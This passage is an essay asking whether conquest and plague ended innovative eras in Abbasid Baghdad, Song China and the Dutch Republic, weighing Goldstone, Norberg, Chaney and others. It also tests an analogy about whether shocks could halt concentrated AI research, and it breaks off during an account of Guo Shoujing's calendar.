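# Conquest, plague and other outside shocks: did they end innovative eras, and could they halt AI research?

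## Innovative eras, outside shocks and the argument from history to AI

Some societies have produced, for a few decades or centuries, far more new techniques and ideas than their neighbours. Common examples of these innovative eras are Baghdad under the Abbasid caliphs (750–1258), China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and Renaissance Italy. All three later lost their lead, and people often blame outside shocks, with Mongol armies blamed for the decline of Baghdad and the Song, and plague for Italy's. They often add that the losses were severe because knowledge was concentrated in a few places. If both claims are right, they may matter for artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of companies and suppliers do much of the leading work. A war, a pandemic or a financial crash might then halt AI research, as conquest or disease supposedly halted the earlier eras.

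### Efflorescences and why they faded

The sociologist Jack Goldstone called the economic version of an innovative era an "efflorescence" in an article for the *Journal of World History*, vol. 13, no. 2 (2002). He argued that many pre-industrial economies had spurts in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together. He was disputing the view that all such economies grew slowly or not at all, with occasional crises. His examples of efflorescences include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China.

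A rise in average income is stronger evidence of innovation when population is growing too. In a farming economy, a catastrophe can raise average income without any invention, because fewer people share the same land. English income per head grew by 0.57% a year between 1350 and 1400, just after the Black Death, and then stayed flat for 250 years.

Holland is the best documented case. In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) used newly reconstructed accounts for the province and found that income per head rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, while the population grew by 37%. The rise came from better ships, commercial farming, land reclamation and the use of peat and wind power. Income per head then stayed below its 1590s level until the 1760s, apart from a brief recovery in the 1640s. Total output kept growing until the 1640s, but for more than a century afterwards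 it was never more than 2% above that peak.

Goldstone thinks this is what usually happened. Once a cluster of new techniques had spread through a society, no further large gains followed, and a growing population absorbed the gains already made. In *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run*, he adds a physical limit, drawing on the historian E. A. Wrigley. Before steam power, mechanical work came from muscle, wind and water, which a society could organise better but could not multiply. His table gives estimates, in 1990 dollars per head per year, of 1,706 for the richest part of China in 1050, 1,872 for northern and central Italy in 1450 and 1,877 for the Netherlands in 1750. No figure in the table exceeds 1,906 before 1800. The estimates are rough. The Chinese ones come from multiplying a national estimate by a fixed ratio, and Goldstone acknowledges that some historians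 think such comparisons are meaningless.

In this account, wars and plagues come after growth has stopped. Societies usually kept their accumulated techniques and capital, so incomes could hold for generations after growth ended, unless war, plague or the loss of a major market destroyed that capital. A conquest could therefore ruin a society that was still rich but had stopped innovating long before, and later observers might wrongly date the end of innovation to the conquest.

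The economic historian Stephen Broadberry (2020), in a reply also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, objects that "efflorescence" lumps together rises in income that are later reversed and rises that hold until the next one. He considers reversal normal, and the plateau a peculiarity of Britain and Holland from the mid-fourteenth century. If anything, his objection makes the case for outside shocks harder to prove, because if incomes commonly fell back as the population recovered, a decline after an invasion may have had little to do with the invasion. The New Atlantis similarly calls the decline of science the rule among civilizations.

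Income is also a poor measure of intellectual output. In *The Divergence of Cultures* (2010), Goldstone judges that the work of Galileo, Boyle and Newton had essentially no effect on the seventeenth-century economy. A society's science and its prosperity can peak at different times, so the later cases should be judged by counts of scholars, books or inventions where historians have made them.

### Shocks, outcomes and the carriers of knowledge

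An outside shock is a sudden disruption that originates outside the innovating society's institutions, such as an invasion or an epidemic. Internal decline is everything that would have gradually weakened innovation anyway, such as exhausted techniques, bad government or increasingly rigid orthodoxy. The two are hard to separate in practice because invaders tend to succeed against states that are already failing.

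The fall of the Ming dynasty in China shows how hard it can be to separate an outside shock from internal decline. In 1644 a rebel Chinese army took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. The Manchus, a people from beyond the Great Wall who had proclaimed their own Qing dynasty in 1636, then seized the city with the help of a Ming general and began to rule China. Goldstone, in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century*, treats the Ming collapse as a political crisis comparable to those of Stuart England and Ottoman Turkey. The Manchu invasion was an outside event, but it succeeded partly because the Ming state was already failing. It seems fairest to count the invasion as a shock, but not to blame it for the damage that the rebellion and the failing state had already done or made likely.

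Qing China, which followed the conquest, doesn't fit any simple story of conquest ending innovation. It is on Goldstone's own list of efflorescences, and the figure of 1,906 dollars, the highest in his table before 1800, is for its richest region in 1700. Intellectual life fared differently. The Manchus needed legitimacy as foreign rulers, and Goldstone describes them vigorously sponsoring Confucian orthodoxy. In the eighteenth century, under the Qianlong Emperor, hundreds of scholars compiled an imperial library of more than three thousand titles while censors destroyed books they judged hostile or too heterodox. If the conquest harmed Chinese thought, some of the harm came from policy more than a century after the fighting.

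A shock can have three outcomes, and the Low Countries supply examples of two:

- Interruption means that innovation resumes in the same place. Holland's output fell in the decade when its war of independence from Spain began, then grew without a break until the 1640s.
- Relocation means that it continues somewhere else. War ruined Antwerp's trade in the sixteenth century, and Holland took over much of the commerce of the Baltic and the north Atlantic.
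- Termination means that it ends for good. SOAS's *The Tigris Still Runs Black with Ink* uses this word for the traditional story about Islamic learning after the fall of Baghdad, a story the essay sets out to revise.

The outcome depends a good deal on what the shock destroys. People, written records, equipment, and institutions with their funds all carry knowledge, and the early steam engine drew on all of them. Thomas Newcomen, who built the first practical one in 1712, had family connections that led to the Royal Society, England's leading scientific body. An earlier inventor, Thomas Savery, had demonstrated a steam pump to the Society. The idea that air has weight had reached England from the work of Torricelli and Pascal, who had needed instruments to measure it. Goldstone argues from this history that nobody could have invented the engine by tinkering without a wider scientific culture.

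Different shocks damage different carriers. An epidemic kills people but leaves books intact, and a fire does the reverse. A financial crisis may leave people, records and machines intact but take away the money that keeps them working together. In AI, written records include software and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone with access can copy as files. Equipment includes specialised computing chips, which nobody can reproduce quickly.

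### The argument in five premises

The argument from the historical cases to AI runs as follows:

1. The era was still productive when the shock came.
2. The shock ended it, rather than something already under way.
3. The shock could do so because knowledge was concentrated, meaning that a few places, organisations or people held a large share of it.
4. AI research is concentrated in the same sense.
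5. A war, pandemic or financial crisis could strike those concentrations hard enough, and soon enough, to stop progress.

The history supports the conclusion only if all five premises hold. If the historical premises failed, AI research could still be vulnerable, because a missile can destroy a chip factory whether or not Baghdad's scholars had run out of ideas by 1258. But the argument would lose its support from precedent and have to rely on present-day evidence alone.

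Two phrases in the list deserve some suspicion. "In the same sense" leaves out the difference between a city full of manuscripts and a company that keeps its model weights in several data centres. "Soon enough" is included because concentration changes. A shock that would cripple AI research this year might be only a minor setback after others have copied the methods and built their own factories.

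Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the past, and there are four ways to check them. The first is to date the era's peak, using a measure chosen before looking at the date of the shock. The second is to see whether innovation was already rising or falling before the shock. The third is to trace the survivors, since scholars who kept working in another city are evidence of relocation. The fourth is to compare the affected place with similar places that the shock did not hit. If those places declined at the same time, the shock probably was not the main cause.

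Holland's economic growth had stopped at least a generation before the invasion of 1672, which might otherwise seem to mark the end of the Dutch Golden Age. That year England and France attacked the Dutch Republic together, and French troops occupied several of its inland provinces. Holland's income per head had peaked in the 1590s and its total output in the 1640s. Some of what the Dutch had achieved also moved to England, where Dutch ideas about property, trade and free speech gained ground after William of Orange crossed with an army in 1688.

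The comparison is cruder but supports the same conclusion. The province of Holland flooded its own land and kept the French out, while Utrecht and Gelderland fell. If occupation had done the lasting damage, Holland should have fared better than they did. Goldstone quotes earlier research by Leo Noordegraaf and Jan Luiten van Zanden, which found that by 1800 decline had put Holland at a disadvantage against other parts of the Republic. The invasion therefore fails premises 1 and 2 as an explanation for the end of Dutch economic growth. This conclusion may not apply to Dutch science, since income is a poor measure of it.

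According to Broadberry, incomes rose in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy after the Black Death, and Britain and the Netherlands kept the gains when population growth returned, but Italy did not. Incomes never rose in Spain, because its population was already sparse and further deaths broke up its trading networks. These differences suggest that much of the plague's economic effect depended on the society it reached.

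### Norberg's rival explanation

The Swedish historian Johan Norberg gives a different explanation for why innovative eras ended in *Peak Human* (2025), which examines seven golden ages: Athens, Rome, the Abbasid Caliphate, Song China, Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic and the English-speaking world since industrialisation. He argues that they flourished because they were open to trade, foreigners and dissent, and that the earlier ones faded when they closed themselves off. In an interview for RNZ's *Decline and fall*, he grants that plague, famine and war often all struck, but says the real ruin was a loss of creativity and hope.

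He describes a recurring "death to Socrates" moment, named after the philosopher Athens executed, when a frightened society starts to punish its dissenters. Self-interest contributes to this reaction. According to Human Progress's review of the book, elites who rose through innovation try to "kick away the ladder behind them", and groups that feel threatened by change turn culture into orthodoxy. In an essay for the IMF (2025), Norberg names pessimism as another cause, which he considers self-fulfilling because people who think effort is futile stop making it.

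He rejects the claim that conquest ended Baghdad's innovative era. In Human Progress' *The Pattern Behind History's Golden Ages*, he says the caliphate had been declining for more than 200 years when the Mongols came, and he blames state-funded religious schools that rewarded conformity. If he is right, premise 1 fails for Baghdad, the most famous case.

Several of Norberg's other cases support his argument less clearly. He dates the decline of Athens from the long war against Sparta. In Song China, Mongol invasion and civil strife came before the Ming dynasty's restrictions on trade and movement. In the Dutch Republic, he attributes the purge of the universities to the panic of 1672. In all three, war came before closure. That is compatible with premise 2, provided the society would have stayed open without the war. Norberg would presumably reply that frightened societies still have a choice,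 but to show this he would need examples of societies that suffered a comparable blow and stayed open.

Goldstone's works discussed here predate *Peak Human*, but they suggest he would accept much of it. In *The Divergence of Cultures*, he observes that most societies responded to traumas such as the Black Death, conquest and rebellion by falling back on tradition and revelation. He also attributes Britain's escape from the old limits to its unusual freedom of thought, which Parliament wrote into law in 1689.

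Goldstone would probably not accept that golden ages ended because societies became less open. He argues that growth fades even in open societies once people have absorbed the new techniques and reached the limits of muscle, wind and water power. Holland's income per head stalled in the 1590s, while the Dutch Republic was still taking in dissenters from all over Europe. He also thinks that nearly all states and churches restrained ideas they considered dangerous nearly all the time, so this restraint cannot by itself explain why an era ended when it did. The order of events in the Dutch case is also in doubt. Goldstone describes the Reformed Church putting pressure on free thinkers in Descartes's day, and Descartes left for Sweden in 1649, more than twenty years before the invasion that supposedly set off the purge.

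Norberg's argument is also hard to test. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, the economist Hans-Joachim Voth points out that cultural traits come in packages, change slowly and act indirectly, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Norberg's seven cases, all chosen because they were golden ages, provide little evidence for doing so. The reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books' *Messy versus Tidy* found his argument a little suspiciously neat, which seems fair. Norberg's dates for Baghdad are still worth checking, because an early decline there would count against the claim that conquest ended its golden age, whether or not closed minds caused the decline.

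Norberg agrees with the argument from history on one point. He says that when Rome or Baghdad collapsed, knowledge disappeared with them, which is close to premise 3. But he rejects applying the argument to the present, because the world now has "more golden age eggs in different baskets" and others would carry on if one country stopped. That is plausible for published science but much less obvious for the factories that make advanced chips.

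## Baghdad and the Mongol conquest of 1258

The Abbasid caliphs founded Baghdad in 762 and made it the leading centre of learning in the Islamic world. They had lost most of their empire long before the Mongols came. The Buyids, a dynasty from northern Iran, occupied the city in 945, and the Seljuk Turks replaced them in 1055. The caliph al-Nasir (reigned 1180–1225) won back some independence, but his successors ruled little beyond Iraq. Norberg's claim that the caliphate had been declining for more than 200 years is therefore sound as political history, but political decline doesn't show whether its science had declined too.

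### The siege and the stories about it

In 1253 the Mongol ruler Möngke sent his brother Hulegu west with an army that modern historians put at between 138,000 and 300,000 men. Hulegu first broke the Nizari Ismailis, a Shi'ite sect that held mountain fortresses in Iran. The caliph al-Musta'sim refused to send troops for that campaign and later rejected a demand to submit. The Mongols surrounded Baghdad in January 1258 and held its eastern wall by 4 February, and the caliph surrendered on 10 February. Soldiers then looted the city and killed its people for a week, until Hulegu ordered them to stop and had the caliph executed. He ordered the city rebuilt and its markets reopened, and left on 8 March.

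The traditional account also says that Baghdad's libraries were destroyed, but two historians question this. According to Löhr (2023) in *Conference Report*, Bruno De Nicola considers the burning of the libraries a stock literary theme, and Metin Yılmaz finds that the primary sources describe most of the libraries as surviving. The website History of Information credits "survivors" with the story that so many books went into the Tigris that the river ran black with ink, but the much-quoted description comes from a historian writing in the sixteenth century, about three hundred years after the siege.

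The story of the caliph's death grew in a similar way. Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, a scholar in Hulegu's service who was probably there, recorded that Hulegu set a tray of gold before the caliph, told him to eat it, and asked why he had not spent it on soldiers. In Marco Polo's version, Hulegu locked the caliph up with his treasure until he starved.

Estimates of the dead run from 200,000 to two million. *Plague and the Mongol conquest of Baghdad (1258)* (Brack, Biran and Amitai, 2024) translates an anonymous Baghdad chronicle in which "it was said" that more than 800,000 died, not counting those who died hiding in wells, canals and cellars. Hulegu boasted of the death toll in a letter to Louis IX of France, and modern works give his figure as either 200,000 or two million. Nobody counted the bodies, refugees from the countryside had swollen the population by an unknown amount, and the Mongols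 liked to exaggerate their massacres to frighten the next city. Two million is very hard to believe, since modern estimates put Baghdad's population at a little over a million at its height.

Disease makes the death toll even harder to estimate. Nahyan Fancy and Monica Green argued in 2021 that the Mongols brought plague to Baghdad, where it broke out after the siege. Brack and colleagues reread the main Persian source and found that it places the epidemic before the army arrived, when hungry refugees had crowded into the city. They accept that disease also spread after the massacre, but find no evidence that it was plague.

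The Mongols told scholars, Christians and merchants who had traded with them to mark their doors so that soldiers would spare their houses. It is unclear how many scholars this saved, but they may have died at a lower rate than the rest of the population.

### Was science still thriving?

The first premise of the argument from history is that the era was still productive when the shock came. The economist Eric Chaney has done the most systematic work on this. His *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (2023) combined modern library catalogues with historical biographical dictionaries to list 42,748 authors. Of these, 31,888 died between 800 and 1500, and he estimates that they make up about 40% of all authors working in the Islamic world in that period. About 4.0% of those who died in the 900s had worked on science. The share was about 3% in each of the next three centuries,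 2.0% in the 1300s and 1.4% in the 1400s.

Chaney attributes the decline to the "Sunni Revival", a shift in power that began in the eleventh century. Government officials had been important patrons of science, partly because algebra and trigonometry helped in their work. As their institutions shrank, madrasas (colleges of Islamic law) gave conservative religious scholars salaries and control over teaching. Officials fell from 8.2% of authors in the 1000s to 1.6% in the 1300s, while authors attached to madrasas rose from 0.3% to 7.8%. In 80 cities where Chaney could roughly date the first madrasa, the share of scientists fell after it opened and showed no clear decline before.

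On his account the Mongols came too late to be the main cause, because science in the eastern Islamic world was declining more than a century before they invaded. It eventually declined in the west as well, where they never went. His regression results convert into the following shares:

| Authors who died in | Scientists in the east (%) | Scientists in the west (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 800–999 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
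| 1000–1099 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 1100–1199 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 1200–1299 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 1300–1399 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1400–1499 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The western figures are noisy, but the eastern ones fall in two distinct steps. The first, in the eleventh century, fits both Chaney's explanation and Norberg's dates. The share then barely changes until the fourteenth century, when it drops by about a third. Most of the authors who died in that century had been educated after the conquest. Chaney's figures for surviving books are similar, with no significant fall in the share on scientific subjects until the fourteenth century, but the biographical dictionaries show a significant fall in the thirteenth.

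So Chaney's data rule out the Mongols as the cause of the first fall but not of the second. He accepts that the invasions may have worsened the decline, because he has other evidence that they did lasting economic damage. It is hard to say more about their role, because madrasa affiliation also rose fastest between the 1200s and the 1300s, and his "east" begins at Alexandria, so it combines cities under Mongol rule with Cairo, which the Mongols never took.

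A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean falling output, because a boom in religious writing can lower the share. Multiplying his shares by his numbers of authors gives roughly 210 scientists who died in the 900s, 140 in the 1100s, 160 in the 1200s and 75 in the 1300s. The sample is incomplete, but these counts don't suggest that science had nearly ended by 1258.

Two other studies agree with Chaney's main result, though neither is fully independent of it. The 2016 version of Chaney's paper used Harvard's library holdings and a book catalogue from seventeenth-century Istanbul, and found that the proportion of scientific books fell in the medieval period. A University of Chicago thesis, *Arabic Science in Decline* (2022), counted manuscripts from more than 2,500 libraries and also found support for the Sunni Revival explanation. It relied partly on Kâtip Çelebi's seventeenth-century catalogue,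 which Chaney also uses.

The historian of science George Saliba rejects the view that science declined early. He argues that it seemed to decline because Western scholars ignored the works of later scientists. He and the historian Sonja Brentjes point to important scientific work done after the madrasas spread. Saliba also notes that many religious scholars did science, so scientists who took religious posts could seem to have disappeared.

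Chaney replies that Western neglect cannot explain the decline, because it also appears in biographical dictionaries written in the Islamic world, some of them before that neglect began. The same sources do record scientists who were also religious authorities, and their share of all scientists rose from about 7% before 1100 to nearly 60% in the 1200s. This evidence answers the charge of miscounting fairly well. It is weaker against Saliba's examples, because a count of authors gives a major astronomer the same weight as the writer of a routine medical handbook. A shrinking group of scientists could still produce outstanding work in one field, as it did in astronomy.

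Such work could also happen in many places besides Baghdad. No good count of centres of learning in 1258 exists. Chaney's 80 cities give some idea of the scale, although not all of them had a madrasa by then. Cairo and Damascus were major centres outside Mongol control when Baghdad fell. Other centres had suffered earlier, including the great centre of Merv in Khorasan, which fell to the Mongols in 1221 with heavy loss of life. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, many Persian scholars, writers and poets fled the invasions to Seljuk territory in Anatolia. The destruction in Khorasan may be a stronger reason than the sack of Baghdad to blame the Mongols for the decline of Islamic science.

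### What carried on in Baghdad

The second premise is that the shock ended the era. The historian Michal Biran tested this for Baghdad in *Libraries, books, and transmission of knowledge in Ilkhanid Baghdad* (2019). The Ilkhanate, the Mongol state that Hulegu founded, ruled the city until 1335. Using Arabic biographical dictionaries, lists of books, and certificates that recorded who had attended the reading of a text, Biran found a thriving intellectual community that the Mongols themselves had helped. Large libraries had reopened for teaching within two years of the siege.

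Much of this depended on Muslim scholars and officials who served the Mongols. The Persian historian Juwayni governed Baghdad for more than twenty years. Ibn al-Fuwati was a boy when the Mongols captured him there in 1258. He later returned and ran the library of the Mustansiriyya, a madrasa that one of the last caliphs had founded. Scholars were also copying philosophical works at the older Nizamiyya madrasa, according to Younes Ajoun's talk at the conference Löhr reports on.

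*The Mongols' Baghdad* (De Nicola and Löhr, 2025), a special issue of the journal *medieval worlds*, contains nine case studies. Stefanie Brinkmann studies al-Qazwini, who died in Baghdad in 1349 and taught hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad. Hadith was taught at the Mustansiriyya, in the caliphs' old mosque and in private homes, and al-Qazwini's network reached Damascus, outside the Mongol state. Stefan Kamola argues that a group of scholars in Baghdad edited a huge history of the Mongols in the 1310s. De Nicola finds that Persian writing in the city increased under Mongol rule, although Arabic remained the main language of scholarship.

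The same pattern appears in individual manuscripts. The Diriyah Biennale Foundation's *A Holy Qur’an valued for centuries* describes a Qur'an that Yaqut al-Musta'simi, one of the great Islamic calligraphers, completed in 1263, five years after the conquest.

The same issue has evidence of real losses. Ghasem Gharib studied a volume of hadith that had belonged to the last caliph. Notes in its margins describe the invasion and the damage to his library, and according to one, the book turned up on the bank of the Tigris. If the notes are genuine, they are a much better source than a sixteenth-century chronicle, but when Gharib presented the manuscript in 2022, specialists debated whether such notes could be trusted. He also found signs that people went on studying from the surviving books. There is no direct archaeological evidence, so Andrew Petersen worked from texts and standing buildings.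 He concludes that many library collections survived, and that the conquest cut Baghdad off from its Arabic cultural network and placed it in a mostly Persian one.

The library of Tripoli, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, was almost entirely lost. CSMC's *A Travelling Folio from Tripoli’s Lost Library* reports that its only known remnant is a single damaged leaf. By contrast, De Nicola analysed almost 200 manuscripts produced in Baghdad in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries.

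Most of this case for continuity, though, concerns hadith, law, history and literature. Nearly all of that is scholarship, some of it excellent, but it doesn't show that Baghdad was still producing new science. Surviving manuscripts are also poor evidence of how much was lost. Biran and the 2025 issue make a strong case that learning resumed in Baghdad, and a weaker one that innovation did. The best evidence of innovation after the conquest comes from 500 kilometres north of Baghdad.

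### Al-Tusi and the observatory at Maragha

Al-Tusi was living among the Ismailis when Hulegu attacked them. In 1247, at their fortress of Alamut, he had finished a new edition of the *Almagest*, Ptolemy's second-century handbook of astronomy. After the Ismailis surrendered in 1256, he went to work for Hulegu. Before the march on Baghdad, another astronomer warned Hulegu that every ruler who attacked the city had afterwards lost his kingdom. Al-Tusi told him that this would not happen and that Hulegu would simply replace the caliph.

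In 1259 Hulegu paid for an observatory at Maragha, in north-western Iran, and put al-Tusi in charge. Some of its books came from conquered libraries. Juwayni had gone through the library at Alamut, keeping valuable works and astronomical instruments and burning what he considered heretical. Later writers said Maragha had 400,000 volumes, a figure about as unreliable as the death tolls. Ibn al-Fuwati looked after the collection before he returned to Baghdad. The staff included Mu'ayyad al-Din al-Urdi, an astronomer and instrument maker from Damascus, and al-Tusi's student Qutb al-Din al-Shirazi.

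They made observations for new tables for predicting the planets' positions, which al-Tusi completed in the early 1270s. They also worked on a theoretical problem in Ptolemy's astronomy. In his system, a planet's motion looks steady only from a point away from the centre of the circle that carries it. This gives good predictions, but medieval astronomers believed that solid spheres carried the planets, and a sphere turning steadily on its own axis could not produce that motion.

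Al-Tusi devised what historians call the Tusi couple, in which a circle of radius *r* rolls around the inside of a circle of radius 2*r*. A point on the edge of the small circle moves back and forth along a straight line, at a distance of 2*r* cos θ from the centre of the large one, where θ is the angle the small circle's centre has travelled. Astronomers could now produce straight-line motion from steady rotations alone, and so keep most of Ptolemy's predictions without his off-centre point. Al-Tusi had worked out an early version before the conquest and gave a full account in 1261. Ibn al-Shatir developed this work further in fourteenth-century Damascus, and Copernicus used equivalent devices in 1543. Historians still debate how he learned of them.

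Al-Tusi's edition of the *Almagest* spread widely too. More than 170 Arabic manuscripts survive, along with Persian and Sanskrit translations, according to Löhr's article in the 2025 issue. A scribe finished one copy in February 1273, while al-Tusi was still alive, and it already included a set of explanatory notes that appears in other copies.

The Maragha observatory is strong evidence against the claim that the Mongols ended Islamic science, but it is a mixed example of recovery. Hulegu gathered scholars who had trained before the conquest, and some of them had already begun to develop the ideas they worked on there. It also depended heavily on royal money and was in ruins by about 1340. The ideas lasted longer because books and students had carried them elsewhere.

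### What ended

The conquest ended the caliphate as a power. A member of the dynasty reached Cairo, where he and his descendants were figureheads for the Mamluk sultans of Egypt. Baghdad went from imperial capital to provincial city, and Tabriz, the new Mongol capital, overtook it. The caliph's library was damaged, and the city lost an unknown but very large number of people.

Biran attributes Baghdad's long-term marginalisation to attacks after the Mongol conquest. The Central Asian conqueror Timur took the city in 1393 and again in 1401, when his troops massacred the inhabitants and razed much of the city, though they spared the mosques and madrasas. The Ottomans captured it in 1534. The city's scholars seem to have been able to recover from a single sack, at least when the conqueror wanted them to.

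The conquest of 1258 interrupted learning in Baghdad, though only briefly at the large libraries. Its effect on astronomy was closer to a relocation, first to Maragha and later to Damascus. The first premise is only partly true, because science in the east had already passed its peak but was still producing important work. The second does not hold in its traditional form, but Mongol conquest, in Khorasan as well as Iraq, may have contributed to the sharper decline of the fourteenth century. Testing this would require separate figures for the cities the Mongols ruled and those they did not.

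## Song China and the conquests of 1127 and 1279

Two separate conquests ended Song rule, first in north China and then in the south. In 1127 the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria who had founded the Jin dynasty twelve years earlier, captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, and carried off the emperor and his father. They went on to take north China. A surviving prince moved the court south, eventually to Hangzhou, and the dynasty lasted there for another century and a half. The Mongols conquered the Jin between 1211 and 1234, then fought the Southern Song for more than forty years. They took Hangzhou in 1276 and destroyed the last Song fleet in 1279.

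### What was new under the Song

Most of the famous Song inventions date from before 1127. Woodblock printing was older but became a large trade under the Song, and Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. An army manual of 1044 gives recipes for gunpowder. The scholar Shen Kuo described a magnetic compass needle in 1088, and a book from about 1119 mentions sailors steering by one. In 1024 the government began issuing paper money in Sichuan, where merchants already used private notes. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) also list iron smelting with coke, seagoing ships larger than any in Europe, and new seed drills and harrows in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*.

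Many historians say Song China had an economic revolution. *Economic Revolution* (Edwards, 2013) puts it in the same class as England's between 1750 and 1850. *Economic restructuring and demographic growth* (Deng and Zheng, 2015) describes doubters such as David Landes as a small minority.

The doubters have a good case on farming. The usual account is that Champa rice, a quick-ripening variety from Vietnam, let farmers grow two rice crops a year. Deng and Zheng reply that the first record of double-cropped rice dates from 1178, and that one crop a year was normal everywhere under the Song. The Japanese historian Osawa Masaaki calls the Song farming revolution an "illusion". Li Bozhong agrees with him in *Was There a “Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point”?* and points out that farmers used the advanced methods in Song handbooks mainly in hill districts, not on the great rice plains.

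### Income per head

Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated Chinese output from records of farmland, crop yields, industry and government. Their figures for income per head, in 1990 dollars, are:

| Year | Income per head |
|---|---|
| 980 | 840 |
| 1020 | 997 |
| 1060 | 962 |
| 1090 | 862 |
| 1120 | 833 |
| 1121–1399 | no estimate |
| 1400 | 991 |
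| 1500 | 852 |

Income per person peaked about a century before the Jurchens arrived and had fallen by 16% by 1120. Innovation could have continued during this decline, because the population was growing by 0.87% a year, faster than the supply of farmland. Broadberry and Zhai try to separate the effects of innovation and population growth by estimating total factor productivity, the output that people get from a given amount of labour, land, capital and education. It grew by 0.13% a year between the 980s and the 1120s, or about 20% in all. So the Song were probably still innovating when Kaifeng fell, even though they were getting poorer. The productivity estimate is uncertain because it assumes that capital grew in line with output, and an average over 140 years can't show whether growth had already stopped by the 1110s.

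The gap in the table is a bigger problem, since it covers both conquests, all of Mongol rule and the civil war that brought the Ming to power in 1368. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that productivity growth averaged −0.03% a year across the gap. That average could have come from a long plateau or from growth until 1200 followed by a collapse.

Even the income estimates at either end of the gap are disputed. Solar, in *China's GDP*, called the 2018 series for government spending implausible. His correction cut estimated income by up to a third, mainly under the Ming, and left the Song as a clear peak. On his figures, China became much poorer between 1120 and 1400. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, answered that better data on spending confirmed their main findings. Solar replied in a paper with nearly the same title, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*,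 that they had dismissed most of his concerns, particularly those about population. The 2018 figures imply that income rose by 19% across the gap, while the growth rates in Broadberry and Zhai imply about 6%. Neither figure is reliable enough to show whether a conquest made China poorer.

### Population in the north and the south

Song censuses counted households and adult men. *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127* (Deng 2013) traces this to an order of 963 that left women out of the tax registers, so the registers list only about two people per household. Historians usually multiply the number of households by 5.4, the average household size in famine-relief lists that counted everyone. On that basis, Deng and Zheng put the population at 33 million in 989 and 108 million in 1100. Other estimates of household size range from 5 to 7.5, which would put the 1100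 figure between 100 and 150 million.

Household counts are still useful for tracking change over time. Jin registers in the north listed a little over three million households in the early 1160s, 6.8 million in 1187 and about eight million in 1207. The Jurchen conquest seems to have killed or scattered a great many people, or at least wrecked the registers, and the north then recovered within two or three generations.

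The Mongol conquest of the north was far worse than the conquest of 1127. A census in 1235–36, just after the Jin fell, found fewer than 900,000 households, a drop of nearly 90%. Deaths can't plausibly account for the whole drop, because Mongol nobles kept many families off the rolls as private dependants and others had fled south. But the comparison with 1127 holds even if deaths explain only a third of it.

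The south did better. Southern Song registers listed 11.1 million households in 1162 and 12.7 million in 1223, and the registers the Mongols took over in 1276 listed 9.4 million. The last count is incomplete, and the losses were very uneven. Sichuan, where the fighting lasted for decades, lost most of its people. In Jiangnan, the rich region around Suzhou, Hangzhou and Nanjing, Li Bozhong estimates that the population was about 8 million in the late Southern Song, 10 million early in Mongol rule and 9 million under the early Ming. He describes the Mongol occupation of the south as "relatively bloodless", since the Mongols had mostly given up massacre as a tactic by then. His Song figure is based on only three prefectures, but it fits other estimates for the 1220s.

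Broadberry and Zhai estimate that China's population fell by 0.20% a year from the 1120s to the 1400s, a total loss of over 40%. Some of that loss came from the civil war of the 1350s and 1360s rather than from the Jurchen or Mongol invasions.

### The move south after 1127

The region around Kaifeng was struggling before the Jurchens invaded. According to Deng and Zheng, the climate cooled by one or two degrees between 1000 and 1120, which cut northern harvests by 10–20%. They also report that Henan, the province around the capital, had the worst droughts and floods in the country. In 1069 an official reported that half the arable land around Kaifeng lay unfarmed. People were already leaving for the south, and the conquest drove many more there. Broadberry and Zhai list this wartime migration among the causes of the south's rise, along with better waterways, new rice varieties and a boom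 in porcelain sales to Arab and Persian merchants.

Invention continued in both halves of the country. In 1132 a Southern Song garrison used fire lances, bamboo tubes packed with gunpowder that were ancestors of the gun. The southern mathematician Qin Jiushao published a general method for solving high-degree equations in 1247. Li Ye, a former Jin official, published a work on algebra in the north a year later.

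The Song did lose some technical knowledge when the court moved south. In the 1090s the official Su Song had finished a water-driven astronomical clock tower in Kaifeng, about twelve metres high. The Jurchens took it apart and carried it to their capital, where it never ran well. The Southern Song court still had Su Song's illustrated book about the clock and tried to build another, but nobody could make it work.

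### Astronomy and algebra under the Mongols

Scientific work in China continued under the Mongols. In 1276, the year Hangzhou surrendered, Kublai Khan, Hulegu's brother and the founder of the Yuan dynasty, ordered a reform of the official calendar. A Chinese calendar was a full set of astronomical predictions, including eclipses, and emperors' prestige depended on it. Much of the work fell to Guo Shoujing, an engineer and astronomer born in 1231 in a part of the north that the Mongols already held.

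Guo needed to know the exact moment of the winter solstice, when the noon shadow is longest. Earlier astronomers had measured the shadow of a pole eight Chinese feet high. Guo used one of forty feet, which made the shadow five times as long and small changes in its length easier to measure. But a long shadow has a blurred edge, so he put a crossbar at the top and projected its image through a pinhole in a small movable plate. His colleagues took measurements at 27 places across the empire.

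The calendar used a year of 365.2425 days, the same length that Europe's Gregorian calendar adopted in 1582. A Southern Song calendar of 1199 had already used this value, so Guo's contribution was to confirm it with much better observations. A greater advance was in handling the Sun's uneven speed. For the first 89 days after the winter solstice, the new calendar gave the Sun's lead over its average motion as

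(513.32*n* − 2.46*n*² − 0.0031*n*³) / 10,000

where *n* is the number of days since the solstice and the answer is in Chinese degrees, about 365 to the circle. The astronomers fitted this cubic curve by taking differences between successive observations, then differences between those differences, where earlier calendars had generally stopped at a squared term. The calendar took effect in 1281, and the Ming kept it in use, with small changes, until 1644.

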